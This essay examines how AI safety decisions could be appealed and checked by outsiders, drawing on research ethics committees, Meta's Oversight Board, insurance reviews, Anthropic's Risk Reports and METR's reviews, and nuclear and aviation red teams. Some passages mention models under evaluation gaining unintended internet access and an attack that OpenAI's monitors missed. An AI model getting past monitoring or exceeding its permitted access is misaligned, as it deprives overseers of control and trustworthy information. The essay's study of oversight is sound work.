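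Researchers seldom use this right. HRA's *Annual report RECs England* for 2021–22 recorded three appeals over new applications, all of which failed. HRA's *Annual report Research Ethics Committees RECs England* for 2022–23 recorded nine, of which six succeeded, two failed and one was still undecided. The following year's report recorded seven, of which four succeeded and one failed; the HRA told the other two applicants to submit new applications. Ten of the 19 appeals over the three years ended in approval. The reports describe all 19 as "allowed", which means only that the HRA agreed to a second review.

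English committees reviewed 3,235 applications in 2023–24, with about one appeal for every 460. Comparing appeals with refusals is more useful. In 2011–12, UK committees refused 393 applications at first review and researchers brought 17 appeals, about one for every 23 refusals. Many researchers probably find it quicker to fix the study and apply again than to appeal. Committees also usually ask for changes before they consider refusing. In 2023–24, they gave 70% of applications other than drug trials a provisional opinion at the first full meeting, which leaves the researcher a chance to respond.

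When a second committee approves a study that the first refused, the first may have made a mistake, or the two may weigh risks differently. The second approval gives the other 62 English committees no guidance on which view to follow. The HRA has a separate exercise for that, called shared ethical debate, which began in 2008 as a check on whether committees were consistent. In late 2023, the HRA asked members individually about paying young people and their families to take part in research. It received 207 responses and sent the results to everyone. An AI safety body could do the same with a disputed threshold, and would learn more about the rule than from reversing one decision.

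### Letting researchers choose their board

IFP, the think tank that wants faster research, proposes letting US researchers submit their studies to another qualified IRB. Federal rules already allow this, but universities usually require academics to use the local board. IFP describes a study of stored tissue samples that waited two and a half years for approval. An independent IRB that saw an anonymised description thought the study would almost certainly be exempt from review, and would have charged $1,105 for a determination in about a week. Companies already use independent IRBs heavily, and these boards reviewed 48% of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25% in 2012.

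A right to leave can also put pressure on a board to change its rules, which an appeal often can't do. If researchers keep leaving because of one pointless form, the board loses business until it drops the form. Most of the researchers IFP interviewed would criticise their own IRB only anonymously, so many of them would probably find it easier to leave quietly than to appeal.

The best-known evidence on speed comes from INVESTED, a flu vaccine trial. Sites that ceded review to a central institutional review board (IRB) got approval in 81 days on average, compared with 121 days for sites that did not. The faster sites also reported higher initial costs and more administrative work, because the process was new to them. *Navigating the challenges of initiating pediatric device trials* describes another trial, whose shared IRB took 11 months to approve the first hospital and then about one month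 for each later one.

These figures are weaker support for choice than they look. The INVESTED sites were not randomly assigned to cede review, so better organised hospitals may have been more willing to do it. A hospital that cedes review also accepts one central board for the whole trial rather than choosing the board it likes best. The study of the trial's ethics reviews, *Transitioning to the National Institutes of Health single institutional review board model*, was designed to measure efficiency, resources and users' opinions. These measures can't show whether the central board protected patients equally well.

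If researchers choose the board and pay its fees, boards may compete by being lenient. In 2009, the US Government Accountability Office sent three independent IRBs a deliberately dangerous-looking protocol for an invented surgical gel. Two boards rejected it, but the third, Coast IRB, approved it and closed soon after the deception became public. One board's failure doesn't show how common leniency is. The Food and Drug Administration considered making researchers disclose earlier reviews, to stop them from shopping for a lenient board, but dropped the idea in 2006 after finding little evidence that the problem was widespread.

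An experiment with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat gives better evidence. Factories normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was above it. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) randomly assigned auditors to some factories, paid the auditors from a central fund and spot-checked their work. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment alone.

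IFP replies that every IRB must follow the same federal rules and that a failed audit could ruin an independent one. But the government audits few boards, as IFP recognises by proposing more staff, spot checks and compulsory accreditation. It would be safer to make those improvements before giving researchers a free choice.

The *UK REC Policy document* (2026) allows only one committee to review a proposal unless the law or the "managed appeals process" requires another. When researchers appeal, the Health Research Authority chooses the second committee, so they can't pick one likely to favor them. If AI developers had to buy safety reviews from outside firms, a government office could assign the firms in the same way.

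### What Meta's Oversight Board can bind

Meta's Oversight Board separates decisions about individual posts from changes to the rules more clearly than most appeal systems do. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals process can ask the Board to restore a post or take one down. The Board chooses which cases to hear, and Meta must follow its ruling on the post. The Board can also recommend policy changes, and Meta must respond to these recommendations but may reject them.

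By July 2026, the Board had issued more than 200 decisions and more than 300 recommendations, according to Board members Yoshino and Lemos. By the Board's count, Meta had adopted roughly 75% of the recommendations wholly or partly. That is substantial influence for a body that can't compel the company to change a rule. However, the figure counts partial adoption as a success, and it counts a clearer explanation to users the same as a new limit on what Meta may remove. The percentage could also rise if the Board stopped asking for things that Meta would dislike.

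In January 2025, Meta ended its US fact-checking programme and loosened its rules on hateful speech. The Board later criticised the company for announcing the changes hastily and departing from its usual procedure. The Board could still rule on individual posts, but it now had to apply policies that Meta had rewritten without it.

A founding member of the Board describes its other weaknesses in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone* (2026). Meta is the only contributor to the trust that funds the Board, and it chose many of the first members. The Board has too many lawyers and too few people from outside North America and Europe. It also mostly reacts to harm after it has happened, which the member considers too slow for AI. The member argues that Meta's money has not compromised the Board's independence. Members are poorly placed to judge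 this, but the Board has often ruled against Meta, for example by restoring a video in which Taiwanese authorities warned people about scams.

Both articles recommend similar bodies for AI companies. Yoshino and Lemos want funding that the company can't take back, published reasons for every decision, and a public response from the company even when a recommendation isn't binding. They also want the body to apply standards that the company can't change for its own convenience. Just Security adds an industry-wide fund, so that no company alone funds the body that judges it, and a mandate to issue guidance before harm occurs. It also suggests that the Board present its annual report directly to Meta's directors.

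The proposals on money and publication would carry over to AI easily. Binding decisions would be harder to obtain, because restoring a post costs Meta almost nothing, while stopping a frontier model could cost its developer billions of dollars. A company might agree to give an outside body the power to make binding decisions, then try to withdraw it the first time a decision was expensive.

The Board can also apply international human rights law when it thinks Meta's own policy is wrong. No comparable body of law specifies how much help a model may give a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. An AI appeal body would often have to judge the company by its own framework, unless a government or a standards committee supplied another measure.

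### What reversal rates can show

US health insurance has an appeal system with more power over individual decisions. Under federal law, a patient whose insurer refuses to pay for treatment on medical grounds can appeal to the insurer and then, usually within four months, to an independent reviewer. The reviewer considers the case afresh and normally has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours in urgent cases. The insurer pays for the review and must follow the decision. But the insurer can keep the policy that led to the refusal and apply it to the next patient.

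The EU has created a weaker right against online platforms. Since 2024, users have been able to take a dispute over a removed post to a private body certified by a national regulator. People who reported a post that the platform left up can do the same. The body normally decides within 90 days. The platform pays most of the cost and must take part in good faith, but it doesn't have to accept the decision.

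| System | Use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| English research ethics committees, 2021–24 | 19 appeals over new applications | 10 approved |
| Insurers on HealthCare.gov, 2023, appeals to the insurer | Fewer than 1% of denied in-network claims | 44% reversed |
| Pennsylvania's independent review of insurers' denials, 2024 | About 500 cases in a state of 13 million people | About half reversed |
| EU dispute bodies, first half of 2025, cases about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok | About 1,800 disputes, against billions of moderation decisions a year | 52% of closed cases reversed |

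The HealthCare.gov figures come from the health policy organisation KFF, the Pennsylvania figures from the state's insurance department, and the platform figures from the European Commission. People are more likely to appeal when they have a good case, a lot to lose or someone to help them with the forms, so these figures don't show that about half of all refusals are wrong.

Suppose a body refuses 10,000 applications, 100 applicants appeal, and reviewers who never make mistakes reverse 60 of the refusals. At least 60 refusals were wrong, and the total would be 9,960 if every refusal that nobody appealed was also wrong. A 60% reversal rate on appeal is therefore compatible with an error rate among all refusals anywhere from 0.6% to 99.6%.

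The success rates in the table are also suspiciously similar for such different systems. George Priest and Benjamin Klein offered a possible reason in "The Selection of Disputes for Litigation" (1984). In their model, people settle disputes when the outcome is obvious, so most cases that reach a court are close, and each side wins about half of them whatever the legal standard. Patients can't bargain with an insurer quite as litigants do, but they often drop hopeless cases, and insurers have reason to concede embarrassing ones.

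The solution is to review some decisions that nobody appealed. If the same reviewers checked a random 100 of the remaining 9,900 refusals and found five wrong, the best estimate would be about 555 wrong refusals in total, or 5.6%. With a sample that small, the true figure could easily be 2% or 11%, but this estimate is still far more informative than the range from the appeals alone. An AI oversight body may make only a few major decisions a year, so outsiders could review all of them.

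### Appeals within standards bodies

Appeals against a standard are unusual because they challenge the rule itself from the start. ANSI, which approves US standards, requires the organisations it accredits to hear complaints from anyone directly and materially affected by a standard. A complainant who is still dissatisfied can appeal to ANSI, which can withdraw its approval of the standard. But ANSI examines whether the organisation followed a fair procedure, not whether the standard is technically right.

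An appeal limited to procedure can leave serious abuse uncorrected. After the steel companies packed the meeting in *Allied Tube*, the supporters of plastic conduit appealed to the fire protection association's board. The board rejected the appeal because it found that the companies had circumvented the rules but not broken them, so the plastic conduit maker had to go to court.

At ISO, national members can appeal on broader grounds, including safety, health and the environment. An appeal against a subcommittee goes to its parent committee, then to the board that manages technical work, and finally to ISO's council. Appeals against drafts must raise a question of principle or a risk to ISO's reputation. Work on a draft can continue during an appeal, up to the final vote, so appealing isn't an easy way to stall a draft.

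Appeals can fail even when four countries bring them. In 2008, Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed against the approval of Office Open XML, a document format developed by Microsoft, largely over how the process had been run. The management boards of ISO and its partner, the International Electrotechnical Commission, declined to take the appeals further, and the standard was published that November. If the dispute had been over an AI safety standard, a charity or researcher who found a technical error could have appealed only by persuading a national standards body to do it for them.

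### Who could appeal an AI safety decision

A developer can usually contest a decision that goes against it. If the European Commission fines a provider of a general-purpose model under the AI Act, the provider can ask the EU's courts to cancel or reduce the fine. Inside a company, executives who disagree with a safety committee can take the matter to the board. But when an oversight body approves a model too easily, the developer has no reason to appeal, and the people the model might harm usually have no right to challenge the approval.

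US courts require anyone who sues to show a concrete injury of their own. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously ruled that doctors who thought the government had made an abortion drug too easily available could not sue, because they neither prescribed nor used it. The Court didn't decide whether the looser rules were safe. Someone who feared that a new AI model would help terrorists would probably have even more trouble, because they could rarely show that they were a likely victim. People who challenge a decision addressed to someone else face a similar obstacle in EU courts.

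Under the AI Act, companies that build products on a general-purpose model can complain to the AI Office about the model's provider, and a panel of independent scientists can send the office a formal alert about a systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether to act. The alert is a useful warning but not an appeal, because the panel can't require anyone to reverse a decision.

One remedy is to give a public advocate the right to appeal approvals. Most US states have an office that represents customers when electricity and gas companies ask to raise their prices, and it can usually challenge the regulator's decision in court. An AI advocate would need technical staff, access to the evidence behind each approval, and funding that neither the developer nor the oversight body controls. Alternatively, a law could let recognised organisations appeal without showing personal harm, as the Aarhus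 Convention does for environmental groups in much of Europe.

Insiders could also start an appeal. If two members of a safety committee dissented from an approval, the case could go automatically to outside reviewers, who would have the evidence and an informed argument against the decision. A company that appointed every member could try to avoid choosing likely dissenters, so this would work best alongside an outside advocate.

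An approval should also be open to review after a model's release if new evidence emerges. UK ethics committees may reconsider a favourable opinion when they receive relevant new information. IFP suggests that a university should be able to complain to federal regulators if it believes an outside IRB has wrongly approved a study, and that the study should be paused while the regulators decide. Pausing a model would help less if its developer had already published the weights, because other people would still have copies.

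A right to appeal against approvals would attract misuse. A competitor could use it to delay a rival's launch, much as McDonnell & Miller used a question about the boiler code to damage Hydrolevel. A sensible rule would let competitors send evidence to the advocate but not appeal themselves, and would let reviewers dismiss a weak case within a few days.

The hardest practical problem is speed. OpenAI released Astra two days after confirming that the model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, and even an urgent insurance review can take three days. An oversight body could require ten days between approval and release, giving the advocate five days to appeal and reviewers five more to decide whether to hold a full hearing. If they hold one, the developer could offer the model to a small group of vetted users until the hearing ends. Ten days is a modest delay for a model that took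 months to train, though a developer in a close race would still object.

The advocate should be able to challenge the test as well as the approval. Nearly every model will pass a cyber test that no longer detects danger, and the developers of the models that pass won't complain about it.

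## Giving outsiders access to test the rules

If everyone who passes a useless cyber test keeps quiet about it, someone else has to look for the fault. An oversight body can let outsiders do this by giving them red-team access, which is the permission and information they need to look for faults in its rules, evidence and procedures. The term comes from military exercises, in which a "red team" plays the enemy.

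### Testing the model and testing the body

Outside testers have mostly tested AI models. A company gives them access to a new model, and they try to get dangerous help from it and report how far they got. Someone testing the oversight body would look at what the company did with that result.

A committee can follow its procedures perfectly and still use a threshold that has nothing to do with danger. Suppose a model scores 40% on the cyber test and the committee approves its release. An outsider could ask whether models that score 40% are less dangerous than models that score 80%, and whether the score supports the committee's conclusion about overall risk, since the test may cover only one kind of attack. They could also check that staff tested the version the company released.

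In September 2026, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It added that many risks depend as much on the controls around a model as on the model itself. Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it evaluates AI models and wants to do more of that work inside companies. But the known facts support it, because OpenAI's monitors did not cover the evaluations in which the attack began, and nobody could have learned that by testing the finished model.

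### What an outside tester needs

Testers need the documents behind a decision, including raw results and internal objections, because a published summary usually leaves out whatever didn't fit the conclusion. They also need to interview staff without a manager present. Employees often know which tests no one trusts anymore, but they will say so only if they know what they may share. The dispute over OpenAI's dismissals shows what can happen when employees don't know what they may share.

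Testers must be free to publish unwelcome conclusions, even if the company can remove real secrets from the text. They need legal protection so that the company can't sue them or close their accounts for doing this work. Finally, the oversight body should have to answer their findings in writing by a set date, because otherwise it can give testers everything they ask for and then ignore what they find.

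### When Anthropic must allow a review

Anthropic has a detailed written procedure for some of this. Every three to six months, it publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models, its safeguards, and its reasons for going ahead. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an outside review of the report is compulsory only if the report covers a model that Anthropic has concluded is past its threshold for automated AI research, and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not meaningfully judge whether they agree with the report.

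The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can each decide that the omissions are that serious. But the company alone decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. If the company wrongly concludes that a model is below the threshold, it also has no duty to let an outsider check.

GovAI criticised version 3.0 of the policy because it required independent review only under narrow conditions and left the company "grading its own homework". Anthropic partly met this objection in April 2026 by letting the trust request a public or private review of all or part of any Risk Report at any time. The trust had not requested one when the August report came out, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The outside reviews of that report went ahead because Anthropic chose to have them.

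Anthropic selects the reviewers after consulting its board, and the trust must approve them. Reviewers must understand how tests of dangerous abilities can give misleading results, and they must have reasons to be candid. For example, the policy says to avoid a team that depends entirely on Anthropic and similar companies for its revenue and reputation. A reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and neither can the people doing the review or their superiors. These people also can't be relatives or partners of Anthropic staff or live with them.

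Reviewers receive the report within a week of when the board and the trust receive it, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days. By then the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report and any plans that depend on it, so the review can correct the next decision more easily than the current one. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and trust consider a report, and that it may later require this.

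### What Anthropic can keep secret

Anthropic may remove material from the public version of a Risk Report to obey the law, protect its intellectual property or someone's privacy, or keep dangerous information from spreading. It must disclose each removal and tries to give a brief reason. It can withhold material from reviewers only if the law forbids sharing it or if sharing it would endanger the company's legal rights, and it expects this to be rare. It may divide a report among several reviewers, as long as each part goes to at least one of them.

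The reviewers then assess whether the evidence is sufficient and the reasoning sound, and say where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. They also judge the removals without revealing what was removed, and must say whether any of it bears on their disagreements with the company. This lets readers know whether the removed material matters to the argument.

The policy bars reviewers from disclosing confidential details such as a model's size and design, but otherwise lets them publish what they like, including complaints about how Anthropic behaved during the review. The policy doesn't require Anthropic to reply. Meta has to respond publicly when its Oversight Board recommends a policy change, and a similar duty would be a small burden on Anthropic.

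The policy also calls for a third party to check about once a year whether Anthropic followed its main procedures. The check doesn't assess whether the results were any good, so Anthropic would pass if it ran the useless cyber test on schedule, sent the report to the right people and published it on time. The trust has no stated role in choosing who does the check, and Anthropic doesn't promise to publish the findings.

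### The survey that could not rule out a danger

METR, the nonprofit that OpenAI also gave access to its records, has published at least five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, starting with a pilot in 2025. Anthropic had argued that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models were very unlikely to contribute to a catastrophe through sabotage, and METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The reviewers saw both the full and redacted versions of the report. Anthropic (2025) asked them whether the redactions were appropriate, and later edited the report to clarify the situation rather than to add safeguards.

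The most informative review concerned the February 2026 Risk Report, in which Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low risk of automating research in a dangerous way. Most of the company's autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey questions.

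The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. If all 16 employees had thought the chance was 45%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the survey would have looked unanimously reassuring. METR recommended adding an option for a chance below 1%, or letting people write in a number.

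The survey's wording may also have pushed people towards reassuring answers. In the introduction, Anthropic told employees that it would use the survey to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level, and the key table covered abilities "that we don't expect to see". Five employees at first gave answers other than "Unlikely". Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers suggested less risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, though it had only summaries of them.

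Anthropic then reported that none of the participants thought the model met the threshold, but one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR (2026) considered this a significant fault in the original report, and expected Anthropic to correct the statement and to describe the improvements to the tools as "modest".

METR also found a gap in the argument. Anthropic's threshold covered dramatic acceleration of AI research as well as full automation, but Anthropic had tried to show only that the model could not fully automate it. AI could speed up research dramatically while people still chose its direction.

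METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests and on months of public use of Opus 4.6 without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field. Based on the report alone, it would probably have disagreed. The committee's conclusion was probably right, but its evidence couldn't support it, and testing only the model would never have revealed this. The same reasoning could easily lead to a wrong conclusion about a stronger model.

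### What the reviews have changed

Most of the changes that METR and Anthropic have described were to the text of the reports, such as the two corrections to the February report. In March, METR also reviewed two drafts of a separate report on sabotage by Opus 4.6, and it expected Anthropic to publish a revised version (METR, 2026). These reviews examined models that Anthropic had already released, so they could not affect those releases.

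METR's reviews were also slow. METR officially began its review of the February report's research section on 6 March and published it on 8 May, nine weeks later. By then Anthropic had a more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the review did not cover. METR's two reviews of the August report appeared about ten and twelve weeks after the report. If a review became compulsory, the 30-day period would be a much tighter schedule than METR has had to meet.

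The terms have improved, however. In the spring, Anthropic could veto METR's review, and METR said it wanted to limit the company to removing secrets. The veto still applied to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), a fairly light review based only on the August report. Anthropic removed nothing from it, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

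Anthropic shared extensive private data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. Anthropic could remove non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had removed any and whether the findings depended on it. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July had been low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is a good reason not to let Anthropic alone decide whether a review is compulsory.

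METR's October 2026 review of OpenAI's internal monitoring also had practical results: outsiders with deep access found gaps, and the company extended its coverage.

Outsiders can make some useful criticisms without special access. In the August report, Anthropic relied partly on its monitoring to catch a misbehaving model. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objected that models under evaluation had gained unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. Anthropic had disclosed these facts itself, and thezvi gave it credit for that. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) even included a review by Claude, the model family whose risks it was assessing. Such a review takes little effort and can find weak arguments, but it is a poor substitute for one by a reviewer whom Anthropic didn't train.

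### Evaluators inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants outsiders to see the material and report their conclusions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six evaluators had company equipment and desks, and that Anthropic could still require them to remove some sensitive findings. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) says the company can no longer veto their conclusions.

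An evaluator inside the company can watch decisions as people make them. A reviewer who reads a finished report can check the case the company chose to make, but may never hear about a danger it left out.

Such access is expensive. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that the two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. It also acknowledged that there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them. Smaller developers could spend much less by letting a reviewer pick one or two important claims and investigate only those. If those developers didn't know in advance which claims the reviewer would pick, they would have to prepare all of them carefully.

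Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small and not independent enough, and because Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar connections might have to withdraw from an audit. Anthropic's rule on conflicts of interest would not cover most of these ties, because it applies to relatives, partners and people who share a home, but not to friends or people who share an office.

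The record so far is better than this criticism suggests. METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May and got much deeper access five months later, so its candour did not end the relationship. But METR agreed in both May and November that the risk was low. Nobody has yet seen how Anthropic would treat an evaluator who concluded that one of its most profitable models was too dangerous to use.

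### Two regulators that sidelined their own testers

The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, began running mock attacks on power plants in 1991 to test their guards. The attackers tried to reach equipment whose loss could damage the reactor, and they exposed significant weaknesses in nearly half of the exercises. In 1998, the NRC cancelled the programme. David Orrik, who ran it, formally objected through the agency's procedure for staff dissent. The press reported the story, and the NRC's chairman restored the exercises within months.

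The restored exercises still had serious limits. In its 2003 report *Oversight of Security at Commercial Nuclear Power Plants Needs to Be Strengthened*, the US Government Accountability Office said that each plant faced an exercise only about every eight years. Plants knew the date well in advance, and many put more guards on duty than usual for the exercise. Congress responded in 2005 by requiring exercises at least every three years. By then, the industry had hired a company to supply the mock attackers, and the same company supplied the guards at about half of the plants, so the attackers would often be testing their own colleagues.

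The NRC also had trouble with the rule that the exercises were testing, which specifies how strong an attack a plant must be able to defeat. In 2006, the GAO found that NRC staff had dropped or weakened some parts of the draft rule after the industry objected. The changes made it look as if the agency had considered what plants could easily afford to defend against, rather than what terrorists might do. If the rule described too weak an attacker, a plant could pass every exercise and still be vulnerable.

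The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had a Red Team that secretly tried to get mock weapons and bombs past airport security. After the attacks of September 2001, one of its leaders, Bogdan Dzakovic, told the Office of Special Counsel that the team had got past security in most of its tests. He alleged that managers had told the team not to write up some findings and not to return to some airports where it had found problems. The office reported in 2003 that an official investigation had confirmed gross mismanagement of the programme and a substantial danger to public safety. The FAA let its testers look for faults but had no working system for acting on what they found.

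A better Red Team might still not have stopped the hijackers. The 9/11 Commission found that airlines' security guidelines at the time allowed knives with blades shorter than four inches, and the hijackers probably used small knives. The Red Team tested whether screeners caught forbidden items, but finding this fault would also have required testing the list of those items.

### Who should choose and pay the testers

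The experiment with pollution auditors in Gujarat is also the best evidence on reviewers who depend on the companies they review. Duflo and colleagues worked with the state regulator and 473 factories over two years. They randomly chose about half of the factories to have auditors assigned to them and paid centrally, while the rest kept hiring their own.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, but the researchers took their own measurements and found that 59% did. The new system made auditors much less likely to pass a factory that exceeded the limit. It also cut the factories' pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, mostly at the dirtiest ones.

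Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm reported more truthfully when the factory was no longer its customer. So although the researchers changed several things together, they could rule out having simply found more honest auditors. In the second year, they also tied auditors' pay to accuracy, and the reports seem to have improved further. The change in auditors' incentives therefore explains the improvement, and that change probably depended on the repeat measurements, because without them nobody could have rewarded accuracy.

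AI companies could copy central payment fairly easily by contributing to a common fund. Random assignment is harder when only a handful of organisations can do the work. Repeat checks may be the most practical part, since a second team could re-examine a few of the first team's conclusions from the same documents. They would work less well than in Gujarat, where an engineer could check a reading by measuring the smoke again, because two competent teams can disagree in good faith about whether a survey of 16 people shows that a model is safe.

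### Safe harbours and compulsory audits

A company can close the accounts of independent researchers who have no agreement with it, or threaten to sue them for breaking its terms of use. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Shayne Longpre and colleagues (2024) proposed that AI companies promise not to take legal action against people who test models in good faith and disclose faults responsibly. They also proposed that companies stop suspending these people's accounts and let an independent party decide who qualifies for these protections. More than 350 researchers, lawyers and others signed an open letter supporting these ideas.

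Changing criminal law would solve only part of the problem. Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told prosecutors not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal computer crime law, but a company can still sue them or cut off their access. People caught misusing a model could also try to use a safe harbour by claiming they were doing research, so it needs clear conditions, such as a duty to report serious faults privately before publishing them.

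These proposals mainly protect people who test models. Someone testing an oversight body would need the protection to cover documents they received lawfully, interviews with staff, and reports to a regulator. Even then, a safe harbour only stops a company from punishing outsiders for investigating, and doesn't require it to show them anything.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, will require large frontier developers to have independent audits every year from 2028. It is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. A company that must have an audit can't avoid criticism by refusing all auditors, although it may be able to choose a more agreeable one the next year if it controls the appointment. A yearly audit will also miss many decisions, since a company may release several important models between audits.

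Much will depend on how broadly auditors interpret their job. An auditor who only compares a company's conduct with its own framework will confirm that staff ran the cyber test on time. To find out that the test is useless, the auditor would have to ask why the company still believes it works.

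## One faulty rule followed through each device

Suppose an AI company's safety committee approves any model that scores below 50 out of 100 on a cyber test. When the committee adopted the test, higher scores meant more dangerous models. Since then, models have learned to attack computer systems by working for hours in teams, but the test still gives one model ten minutes on its own. Dangerous models now score about 30, just like harmless ones, and the committee approves them all.

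A misleading score can also prevent the deeper study that would expose it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a passage of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework that says the Safety Advisory Group decides when to request such a study of a model whose routine scores suggest it may be near a Critical ability. If those scores are too low, the group has little reason to request one.

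How long the faulty rule lasts depends on which devices the invented committee has. The numbers for its reviews, appeals and votes are illustrative.

### How long the fault lasts

Suppose the committee reviews the test every *T* years, and each review has a probability *p* of catching the fault. The fault can appear at any time between two reviews, so the next review is *T*/2 away on average. Catching the fault takes 1/*p* reviews on average, just as a coin takes two tosses on average to come up heads. The first review comes after *T*/2, and each of the other 1/*p* − 1 reviews adds another *T*. The mean time to correction is therefore:

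*T*/2 + *T*(1/*p* − 1) = *T*(1/*p* − 1/2)

With a review every two years and *p* = 0.5, the mean is 3 years, and with yearly reviews it is 1.5 years. California's SB 53 requires large developers to review their frameworks at least once a year, according to AGORA's copy of the law, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). But 1.5 years is still a long time to rely on a faulty test, because a company may release several models in that time. Quarterly reviews would reduce the mean to four and a half months.

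The committee could also allow outside appeals against the test itself. If these succeed at a rate of 0.2 a year, appeals alone take an average of 5 years to correct a fault. Two-year reviews alone take about 3 years. If the two work independently, together they average about 8 corrections in 15 years, or one every 1.9 years, so even a slow appeal system can shorten the average wait by more than a year.

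### Faults that reviewers never notice

The formula assumes that every review is a fresh chance to catch the fault. Engineers who test safety equipment, such as emergency shutdown valves, have found this too optimistic. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Testing and Maintenance* defines a test's coverage, the *p* in the formula, as the probability that the test reveals an existing fault. But their *Imperfect Proof-Testing* separates faults that a routine test can reveal from those it can't, which may stay hidden until an emergency or a complete overhaul.

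For the committee, *p* = 0.5 could mean that its reviewers always notice half of all faults and never notice the rest. With two-year reviews, they would correct the noticeable faults after one year on average. Suppose outsiders also rebuild the test from scratch every ten years, which corrects the other faults after five years on average. The mean across all faults is again 3 years, but switching to yearly reviews reduces it only to 2.75 years, not 1.5.

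A committee whose members reread the same papers at every review is probably closer to this version. They might rerun the cyber test, confirm the scores and find nothing wrong, because nobody asks whether attackers still work alone. Such a committee would gain more from new reviewers than from more frequent reviews.

### What frequent reviews cost

Each review also gives the company a chance to argue for a weaker rule. Suppose each review has a 10% chance of wrongly weakening a sound rule. With a review every two years, the rule survives all five reviews in a decade with probability 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59%, so the chance of at least one weakening is 41%. That chance rises to 65% with yearly reviews and almost 99% with quarterly ones.

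Breast cancer screening is a real example of the same arithmetic. Ho, Bissell and colleagues (2022), in *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening*, estimated from the records of about 900,000 US women that 38.1% of those who had a digital mammogram every two years would get at least one false alarm in ten years, compared with 56.3% of those who had one every year. A single mammogram gave a false alarm 9.5% of the time on the two-year schedule and 8.2% on the yearly one. Treating each mammogram as independent gives ten-year figures of 39% and 57%, close to the study's estimates. This calculation may be less accurate for a safety committee, because a company can learn from each failed attempt to weaken a rule.

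Frequent checks can also cause mistakes. *Controls and Machine Protection Systems* (2016), a guide to safety systems for particle accelerators, warns that testing equipment too often makes human error more likely.

The figures of 41% and 65% may make yearly reviews look worse than they are, because they leave out how long each weakening lasts. Suppose each later review has a 0.5 probability of restoring a weakened rule. Yearly reviews cause more weakenings but also repair them sooner. In the long run, the rule is weakened one sixth of the time on either schedule, because repairs balance new weakenings at that share. But a company that has built a product around the weaker rule will resist restoring the old one. It may also release a dangerous model before the rule is restored, and if it publishes the weights, no later review can undo that.

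It can be hard to tell whether a company is weakening a rule or correcting it, because it can give the same reasons for both. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 described a test of whether a model could run an online influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored in the range associated with one of the company's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared too easy for current models and partly because its targets were simulated people. These reasons are sensible, and Anthropic disclosed them, but a company that disliked a score could give them too. A committee could reduce the temptation to dismiss unwelcome scores by treating an inconclusive score as a fail until it has a better test.

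### Requiring more votes to loosen the rule

Suppose the committee has nine members who are each right 70% of the time, as in the earlier voting example, and every review includes one proposal to weaken a sound rule. The proposal passes about 10% of the time if it needs five votes, as above, and 0.4% of the time if it needs seven. Requiring seven votes to loosen the rule doesn't slow the correction of the cyber test, because that correction makes the rule stricter and still needs five votes.

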